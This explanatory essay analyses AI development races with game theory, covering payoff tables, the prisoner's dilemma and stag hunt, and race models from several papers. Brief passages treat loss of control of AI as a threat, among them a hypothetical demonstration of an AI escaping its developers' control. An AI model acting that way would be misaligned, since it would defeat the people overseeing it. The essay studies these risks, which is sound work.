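# Whether technology can be used well without global coordination, and how a well-meaning actor fares when others defect

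## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Companies and states compete to develop powerful technologies, some of which can seriously harm people who have no part in the competition. A developer that wants to be careful must consider that rivals may use the delay to overtake it. If enough developers reason this way, all of them may hurry and reach an outcome that none of them wanted. Game theorists have studied situations like this since 1950, and in 2026 the people building AI began to describe their own situation in these terms.

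On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models of their time, published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, not that anyone slow down immediately. The tools would allow pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping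 development.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so some of the people complaining of competitive pressure also help to create it. The statement's page listed 1,171 names. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher count a day after publication, and by 4 August the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, put the number above 1,300.

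### Three claims

Arguments about pacing tend to mix three claims. The necessity claim is that people cannot use technology well without global coordination. The outcompetition claim is that whoever holds back alone loses out to rivals who do not. The achievability claim is that a very good future is within reach with global coordination. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, came close to making all three in a brief comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and that "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His statement about unwillingness only loosely matches the outcompetition claim, because it reflects what the actors fear would happen to them, and they could be wrong.

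Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, necessity can hold without outcompetition. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A physicist who refused to work on the subject would lose nothing to competitors. Cities would still be destroyed, because a few people somewhere would want to destroy them, and no country could remove the danger by policing only its own territory.

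A well-meaning actor can be outcompeted even when global coordination isn't necessary. Suppose one boat limits its catch on an overfished lake. The other boats take the fish it leaves, and its owner may go out of business. If the lake lies inside one country, that country's government can set a quota for every boat without any other state's agreement.

Necessity can also hold while achievability fails. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) coined the word "singleton" for a world order with one top-level decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own rule. A singleton could end arms races that independent states might never end. It could also be a dictatorship, and "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and more successful societies nearby offer a model for reform. None of this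 would be possible under a bad singleton. Achievability can hold without necessity if a technology does little harm even in careless hands, since a coordinated world and an uncoordinated one might then both use it well.

The most exact version of the claim that global coordination is necessary is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from his 2019 paper of that name. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups within their borders from doing what nearly everyone abhors. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, and a few people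 would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. The hypothesis is narrower than the claim that all technology needs global coordination. It concerns a level of technology that people may not have reached, and its remedy includes policing within states as well as governance between them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

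### Standards of good use and forms of coordination

Whether any of the claims is plausible depends on what "used well" means. The lowest standard is avoiding catastrophe. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A world could avoid such devastation even if a single state or a small group used a technological lead to take almost everything for itself. A more demanding standard therefore also requires that the gains are shared widely.

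A still more demanding standard is the best future that people could feasibly reach. *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) separates surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophe, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if we survive. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80 per cent, and a surviving world can expect a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them, but the example shows how someone could regard a peaceful, prosperous world as far short of success.

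Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a scale for such percentages by comparing gambles. Eutopia is its term for the top of the scale. Suppose people could either have some lesser future for certain or toss a coin, with heads bringing eutopia and tails bringing extinction soon. If the coin toss is the better choice, eutopia is more than twice as good as the lesser future. A "mostly great" future is more than halfway from extinction to eutopia on this scale.

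If each standard includes the ones below it, then any world that fails a low standard fails the higher ones too. As the standard rises, the necessity claim therefore gets easier to defend, while achievability gets harder to defend. It is easy to argue for necessity at a high standard and then mistakenly apply the conclusion to a lower one. For example, showing that only a coordinated world could reach eutopia does not show whether an uncoordinated one would survive.

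"Global coordination" means that all actors able to do serious harm follow compatible rules. This could happen in three ways. The actors could sign a treaty, keep their independence, and check on one another. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. The actors could instead submit to a central authority, which might be a democratic world republic or a tyranny. Or, without a treaty or a central authority, each could hold back because it expects the others to do the same and expects to lose by defecting.

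Bostrom describes how coordination by mutual expectation might spread through a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can tell who complies, the rest have a self-interested reason to join. He counts a world united by such a code as a singleton too, provided the code is prescriptive enough to steer the whole world's behaviour. For most purposes it is better to distinguish such a code from a world government, since a code has no office for a dictator to seize.

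### Reading a payoff table

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies' situation as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In September 2026, Connor Martin suggested in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that the companies themselves see it as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". The phrase has an exact meaning, and working through it introduces most of the terms needed to discuss the subject.

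The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example with numbers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Police question two people separately about a joint crime. If both stay silent, each gets 2 years in prison. If both confess, each gets 10. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 12. The table shows years in prison as negative numbers, so a higher number is better. Your choice determines the row, and the other prisoner's determines the column. Your result comes first in each cell.

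| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | −2, −2 | −12, 0 |
| You confess | 0, −12 | −10, −10 |

If the other prisoner stays silent, you serve no time by confessing and two years by staying silent. If the other prisoner confesses, you serve ten years by confessing and twelve by staying silent. Confessing saves you two years either way, so it is your dominant choice, meaning the one that is better for you whatever the other player does. The other prisoner faces the same options and has the same dominant choice, so you both confess and each serve ten years.

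That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A prisoner who switched to silence alone would serve twelve years instead of ten. Joint silence is not an equilibrium, because each prisoner could do better by switching to confession. But if both switched from confession to silence, each would serve eight fewer years. Economists call a change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The dilemma is that neither prisoner can make this improvement alone.

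Staying silent is what game theorists call cooperating, taking the action that is better for the group if all take it. Confessing is defecting, taking the action that gains at the others' expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses the standard letters for the four possible results. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Here T = 0, R = −2, P = −10 and S = −12. Any numbers will do as long as

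T > R > P > S.

Only the order of the payoffs matters. A player does not need to know how the other ranks the outcomes, because defecting is better whatever the other does. The payoffs can measure any goals, including unselfish ones, as long as the two players' goals differ in a way that produces this order.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists. Flood and Dresher doubted that a Nash equilibrium is the natural solution of a game, and their colleagues did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds differ from a single one.

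In a technology race, "cooperate" in the table means going carefully and "defect" means racing. S is the outcome for a company that slows down alone, which Axios describes as risking commercial, strategic and technological defeat. T is the lead its rival gains. If both companies rank the outcomes T, R, P, S from best to worst, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the newspapers call it. If they rank them differently, they are playing another game, such as a stag hunt, chicken or deadlock, and the prospects for cooperation change.

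### Why good intentions do not settle it

Parfit divides the remedies for such dilemmas into political ones, which change the situation by making defection impossible or disadvantageous, and moral ones, which change the people. People might become trustworthy, or unwilling to benefit from others' restraint without sharing in it, or more altruistic, or disposed to do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. He thinks the moral remedies are often the best and often the only attainable ones. But he sees a gap in one of the most common, the reluctance to free-ride. People who dislike free-riding will want to do their share once they are assured that many others are doing theirs, but their dislike cannot by itself create that assurance.

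Suppose both prisoners are well-meaning actors, who would prefer that everyone cooperate and will bear some cost to cooperate themselves. Each would feel so bad about betraying a silent partner that going free would be no better than five years in prison, so T falls from 0 to −5. Each prisoner now does best to stay silent if the other stays silent, which makes joint silence a Nash equilibrium, but still does best to confess if the other confesses. The economist Peter Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, credits Amartya Sen with separating this "assurance problem" from the prisoner's dilemma itself. In an assurance problem, everyone would cooperate if confident that the others would, but without enough confidence everyone defects.

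Whether silence is your better choice depends on how confident you are that your partner will stay silent too. Let *p* be the probability that they do. Silence is then worth −2*p* − 12(1 − *p*) on average, and confession is worth −5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), so silence is better if *p* is above 0.4. (In the original dilemma no value of *p* is high enough, since confession is always two years better.) If the lone cooperator serves 30 years instead of 12, the required *p* rises to about 0.87. Trust that was ample before can now be far too little, even though neither person's character has changed. Similarly, if slowing down alone could destroy a company or leave a state insecure, two sides may keep racing even when both have good intentions.

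If each prisoner cared about the other's years in prison as much as their own, silence would be the better choice whatever the other did. Companies and governments are seldom free to be that impartial, and their duties to particular people put them in the same position as the selfish prisoners. Parfit imagines two parents who cannot communicate, each able to save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. Each saves their own child, as a good parent should, and both children suffer the greater harm. He extends the point to lawyers, who have duties to their clients, and to governments, most of which believe they ought to put their own citizens first.

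Concern for outsiders can even leave them worse off. Kaushik Basu (2020), in *The Samaritan's Curse*, constructs a game in which two rich players each choose A, B or C, and a poor bystander's income depends on the pair of choices. If the players are selfish, the only equilibrium is for both to choose B, which gives each of them 104 dollars and the bystander 6. If both chose A, each would get 102 and the bystander 20. Now suppose each player values the bystander's dollars as much as its own. Starting from B, a player will switch to C because it loses only 2 dollars while the bystander's income rises from 6 to 10. But the switch also cuts the other player's income to 80, and that player's best response is to switch to C as well. Both then stay at C, and the bystander gets 4. Both choosing A is not stable either, because a player who moves from A to B gains 18 dollars while the bystander loses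 16.

Basu chose the numbers to make this result possible, so the game is not evidence that kindness usually does harm. His players also care about the bystander but not about each other. If they weighed all three incomes equally, joint A would be stable, with a total of 224. But joint B would also be stable, at 214, because either player would lower the total by switching alone. Even fully impartial people can therefore be stuck in a worse outcome until something allows them to switch together.

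In a well-organised democracy, a vote can solve a coordination problem. Nations have no government above them, and Parfit cites the spread of nuclear weapons as a problem that may be hard to solve for this reason. Without a government, it still helps if the parties know what the others think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination mechanisms. He also wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

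## Whether a technology race is a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals in a technology race face a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is the better choice whether the opponent is careful (T > R) or also races (P > S). A disaster that would hurt everyone can reverse either comparison. In that case the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and a well-meaning actor needs a different remedy.

### Five games in one example

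Imagine two developers working towards a technology worth 10. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and they share the prize, so each gets 5. A developer that races alone takes the whole prize, but with probability *p* it causes a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each of them 20. If both race, each expects half the prize, and the probability of disaster is *r*. The expected payoffs are

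R = 5

T = 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*

P = 5(1 − *r*) − 20*r*

S = −20*p*

S is negative because the disaster also harms the careful developer, which did nothing to cause it. Changing only the two probabilities produces four different games.

| *p* | *r* | R | T | P | S | Order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 5 | 7 | 1.25 | −2 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 7 | −5 | −2 | T > R > S > P | Chicken |
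| 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 | −2.5 | −4 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | −7.5 | −4 | R > T > S > P | Harmony |

Racing is the better choice against a careful rival if *p* is below one in six, and against a rival that is already racing if *r* is below 0.2 + 0.8*p*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-meaning developer that holds back alone lowers the risk of disaster from 15 to 10 per cent, but its own payoff falls from 1.25 to −2 and its rival's rises to 7. A developer that is sure its rival will be careful still gains by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a rule with penalties.

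The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch small game alone. Racing alone is now worth 4, less than the 5 from joint care, so a developer that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to race. But if it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing too, because it then loses 2.5 instead of 4. Care has the higher expected payoff if the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to be careful. A well-meaning developer in a stag hunt therefore needs good evidence about what its rival will do, and may not need penalties.

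Chicken reverses this reasoning. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates the game with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each wants to drive on if the other will swerve, but both die if neither swerves. With the numbers in the table, being careful has the higher expected payoff if the rival is *less* than 60 per cent likely to be careful, because a developer whose rival races loses 5 by racing too and 2 by staying out. In two equilibria, one developer races and the other yields. In a third, each chooses at random and is careful 60 per cent of the time, so both race 16 per cent of the time.

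In a game of chicken, a reputation for caution can be a disadvantage, because if a developer promises to be careful whatever happens, its rival's best reply is to race. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and AI points out that both drivers have reason to commit first, by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. If two developers commit to racing at the same moment, they bring about the worst outcome for both.

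In a Harmony game, a developer does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. Even a selfish developer would therefore hold back, and a well-meaning one doesn't need an agreement with its rival or trust in it.

Deadlock, with the order T > P > R > S, can't arise in this example because racing adds risk without adding to the total prize. It can arise if racing brings the technology sooner and so raises the prize from 10 to 14, while *p* is only 0.03 and *r* only 0.05. If both race, the outcome is then worth 5.65 to each developer, more than the 5 from joint care. A well-meaning actor has nothing to offer such a rival in negotiation, though outsiders exposed to the risk may still want to stop both developers.

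A deadlock can become a prisoner's dilemma as risk builds up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster at the end. If the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent, both would do better by always being safe, although unsafe development still earns more points in each round.

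### The argument from shared disaster

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the usual argument that states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they face a prisoner's dilemma. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. In the supposed dilemma, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They argue that racing greatly increases the risks of war and of losing control of AI, and that winning might not bring the domination that advocates of racing expect. They think racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does.

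*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, states the objection in algebra. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is the same act as firing it. On this view, a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeded. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

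The essay assigns W to winning the race with an AI that stays under control, −W to losing to a rival who manages this, and D, a large negative number, to a loss of control, which ruins both sides. If nobody builds a superintelligence, both get 0. With *p* as the probability that the winner loses control,

R = 0

T = (1 − *p*)W + *p*D

P = *p*D

S = −(1 − *p*)W + *p*D

Racing alone is better than a joint pause only if T is above 0, which requires *p* to be below W/(W + |D|). If doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10 per cent, and if doom is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Above the threshold the race is a stag hunt, because P is still higher than S, so each side prefers to race if the other does. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival, so fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt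 back into a prisoner's dilemma, although it does increase the trust that a pause requires.

On the essay's assumptions, an agreement to pause is therefore stable at risk levels that several heads of AI companies have publicly accepted. But this also assumes that they weigh doom against victory as the essay does. A leader who thinks superintelligence would save them from dying of old age might value winning almost as much as they fear doom.

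Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND reach the same pair of games by another route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to a baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of being first, instead of one half, and any acceleration costs both countries *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

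(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, if the inequality points the other way. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating against a careful rival gains 24 on average. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 24.

Neither model produces a game of chicken, because in both, one racer creates as much danger as two. Setting *r* equal to *p* in the worked example has the same effect, leaving only a prisoner's dilemma when both are below one in six and a stag hunt when they are above it. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they mention, as a possible extension, that risk might rise if both countries accelerate. That change makes chicken possible, because if a second racer adds enough danger, a careful actor should stay out of the race even when its rival won't.

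Others call the race a stag hunt for different reasons. Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that the same beliefs make a race likely to end in war or loss of control, which makes it a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Babic and Wong instead point out that one country's use of an AI model needn't prevent another's, and that cooperation in trade and policy could benefit both. In the worked example, if such gains raised the payoff for joint care from 5 to 8, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt with no change in the risk. But even if countries can share software, the first to build a far stronger system might gain military control over the others, which is what worries advocates of racing.

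*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that what people do is weak evidence of what serves them, so the fact that companies and states are racing doesn't show that they benefit from it. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

### Why the dilemma might last

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes the opposite case. It accepts that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but expects them to turn into stag hunts. Fishers meet repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who cheats. Overfishing also leaves fewer fish to take, so they gain less by cheating each year, and everyone can see the stock falling. As the damage grows, a healthy fishery becomes worth more to each fisher than a last big catch.

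AGI might offer no such correction. A lead in AI doesn't shrink with use, and may grow. There may be only one decisive round, so nobody could punish the winner afterwards. Warning signs, such as a rival's progress or safety failures, are mostly hidden. Nuclear weapons raised similar problems, but a country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, others could detect tests from far away, and diplomats had decades to build institutions. The author doubts that fear of one's own AI deters as well as fear of retaliation, because the danger is only probable and many people dispute it.

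If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, these differences make it harder to escape. But they don't show that T is higher than R, which the author's payoff table assumes. The author concedes that a racer wins the prize only if it keeps control of what it builds, and that racing makes keeping control less likely. If the risk of losing control is high enough, racing alone is worse than joint care and the game is a stag hunt. The disagreement with *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is therefore largely about how high that risk is, and whether anything will persuade the racers of it in time.

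### Two models of a shared catastrophe

A more serious challenge to the argument from shared disaster accepts that both sides would suffer and concludes that they will race anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are each able to deploy an AGI worth V to the winner. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and otherwise each state loses D. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

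Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose that V is 4, I is 1, D is 20 and π is 0.8. The leader can expect to lose 1.8 and the follower to lose 4, so each state would rather deploy first, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first therefore beats following whenever πV is greater than I, which in this example means whenever V is above 1.25. A state choosing only between deploying and doing nothing would wait until V was above 6.25.

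Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse leaves the lower limit at 1.25 but raises the upper one to 51.25. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which states act against their own interests instead of deterring them. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more terrible war gives it more reason to wait. Waiting has no such value in Tan's race because it doesn't protect a state from the disaster.

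In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Unlike in the earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than a victory is good.

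Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. Above about 1.6, a joint pause is stable. Above about 8.9, each state does better to pause even if its rival races. They call the game "Preemption" below the lower threshold, "Trust" between the two, and "Safe Harmony" above the higher one. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In a fourth game, "Subversion", one state is well ahead and pauses, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

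The models differ most in their assumptions about what the rival will do. In Tan's, a state that waits can be sure that its rival will deploy at once, with the same risk of disaster. If the rival instead deploys only with probability *q*, and both states get 0 if neither deploys, waiting has an average payoff of −4*q* in the numerical example. Deploying has a payoff of −1.8, so waiting is better if *q* is below 0.45. The loss from disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a worse disaster strengthens the case for waiting.

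The two models also differ in what a state gives up by pausing. In Tan's model, the follower loses the whole prize. In the moratorium model, when both states pause, each still has an even chance of winning, with no risk of catastrophe. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, which makes it more attractive than giving up superintelligence would be. A state that pauses alone still wins about 18 per cent of the time, and because it wins safely, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. A high enough C can therefore justify pausing against a racer in the moratorium model, which no value of D can do in Tan's.

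Tan's result is a good account of what happens when a state knows that its rival will deploy. In the worked example, this means comparing P with S. When *p* equals *r*, P is higher than S by 5(1 − *r*), however bad the disaster. But P is also higher than S in a stag hunt, where joint care is still an equilibrium. Whether the rivals can reach it depends on how T compares with R, which Tan leaves out by taking the rival's acceleration as given. He defends this by arguing that the race has already begun, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it begins.

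A race that has begun can still slow down if the rivals can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. If the firms respond only to their current positions, they race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium. Waiting is still somewhat valuable because the leader can pause to let safety catch up and a firm that is behind still makes money. Waiting is less valuable if firms can hide their progress. The longer a firm's newest capabilities stay secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing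 is to sustain.

Tan's conclusion therefore applies best to a final, winner-takes-all deployment that nobody can delay by holding back. A well-meaning actor has more room to influence its rivals before that point. Dividing the prize would also weaken the incentive to rush. Under Tan's formula, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of the prize would raise the value at which a state rushes to deploy from 1.25 to 6.25.

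### When rivals disagree about the risk

Developers' beliefs about *p* and *r* determine which game they think they are playing, but their payoffs depend on the true values. Suppose that both developers in the worked example believe that *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.15, when the true figures are 0.2 and 0.5. They think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race, each expecting to gain 1.25. The true expected payoff for each is −7.5. Care would have been best for each of them whatever the other did, but neither knows it. Developers can also be wrong about the prize, and a belief in an imaginary one can keep them racing.

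Roussel and colleagues accept that perceptions drive decisions, and they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. But in their model, both states have the same value of C. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and both groups leave cases where the countries disagree to future work.

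Disagreement about the risks can prevent cooperation even if only one developer is complacent. Suppose one developer puts the risks at 0.2 and 0.3, and so sees the game as a stag hunt, while its rival puts them at 0.1 and 0.15. The rival thinks racing is best whatever the other developer does. If the worried developer knows this, it expects to lose 4 by being careful and 2.5 by racing, so it races too. If it were more worried and put *r* at 0.5, it would choose to be careful, leaving the technology to the developer that takes the danger less seriously.

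Two developers who both see a stag hunt may still race if each thinks the other sees a prisoner's dilemma. Telling each other about their fears is of limited help, because in all four games in the table, a developer does better when its rival is careful, whether or not it plans to be careful itself. Each therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and the other has a reason to discount its warnings. Evidence that both can check for themselves, such as a public demonstration of an AI system escaping its developers' control, is more persuasive because neither has to take a competitor's word for it.

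Rivals may also agree that a disaster would be terrible but disagree about who is more likely to cause it. Tan calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". Suppose each state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, so at least one of them is wrong about whose is safer. With D at 20, each believes that deploying first would reduce expected harm by 2, which is more than the deployment cost of 1. Each would then rather deploy than let its rival do so, even if the AGI had no other value to it. The worse the disaster would be, the more harm each state believes it can prevent by deploying first, so alarm speeds up the race.

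## How rivalry lowers safety in models and experiments

In the games described so far, a developer either is careful or races. Real developers can also be partly careful, for example by testing a system for one month when six would be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, which makes it possible to calculate how far safety falls when every team does what is best for itself and how much a single careful team can achieve.

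### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's AI gets built, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

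A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all teams are then in the same position, they choose the same *s* in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, imagine one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

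- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. The total gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The total loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

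Safety rises with μ because μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it often does. Enmity lowers safety by making it worse to lose. The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness causes harm only if that team wins. With ten teams, each wins a tenth of the time, but a small cut in safety improves a team's chances as much as it would with two.

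With enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, five teams choose *s* = 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. If enmity among those five teams fell to 0.4, they would all choose complete safety.

Extra competitors also add danger in more recent models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds in building AGI.

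### When knowing more adds danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can make a race more dangerous by learning how capable they are. The table shows the results for two teams when *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Winner's level of safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Their own capability | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the loser, up to 1 | 5/12 |

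If the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, the formula gives *s* = 1, or complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, a weak team lowers its safety because it would otherwise probably lose. A strong team can be more careful, but it cannot exceed the complete safety it would have chosen without that knowledge. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

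If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without risking its lead, because the other team could overtake a more careful leader by dropping nearly all its own precautions. A lead of 1 or more allows complete safety, but the lead is smaller than that three times out of four.

Public knowledge of teams' capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they also know each other's. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's.

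Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested how much of this depends on the best score always winning. They gave luck a role in a race between two states, so that the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*m*Δ))

where Δ is its lead in score, e is here the mathematical constant, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the race turns into Armstrong and colleagues' model.

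In a numerical example with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is, was above about 6. In less decisive races, two closely matched states gain little by neglecting safety, and a state that can see it is far behind stops trying. Complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private information. Whether a careful company should reveal its progress therefore depends partly on how decisive a small lead would be, which nobody knows for AI.

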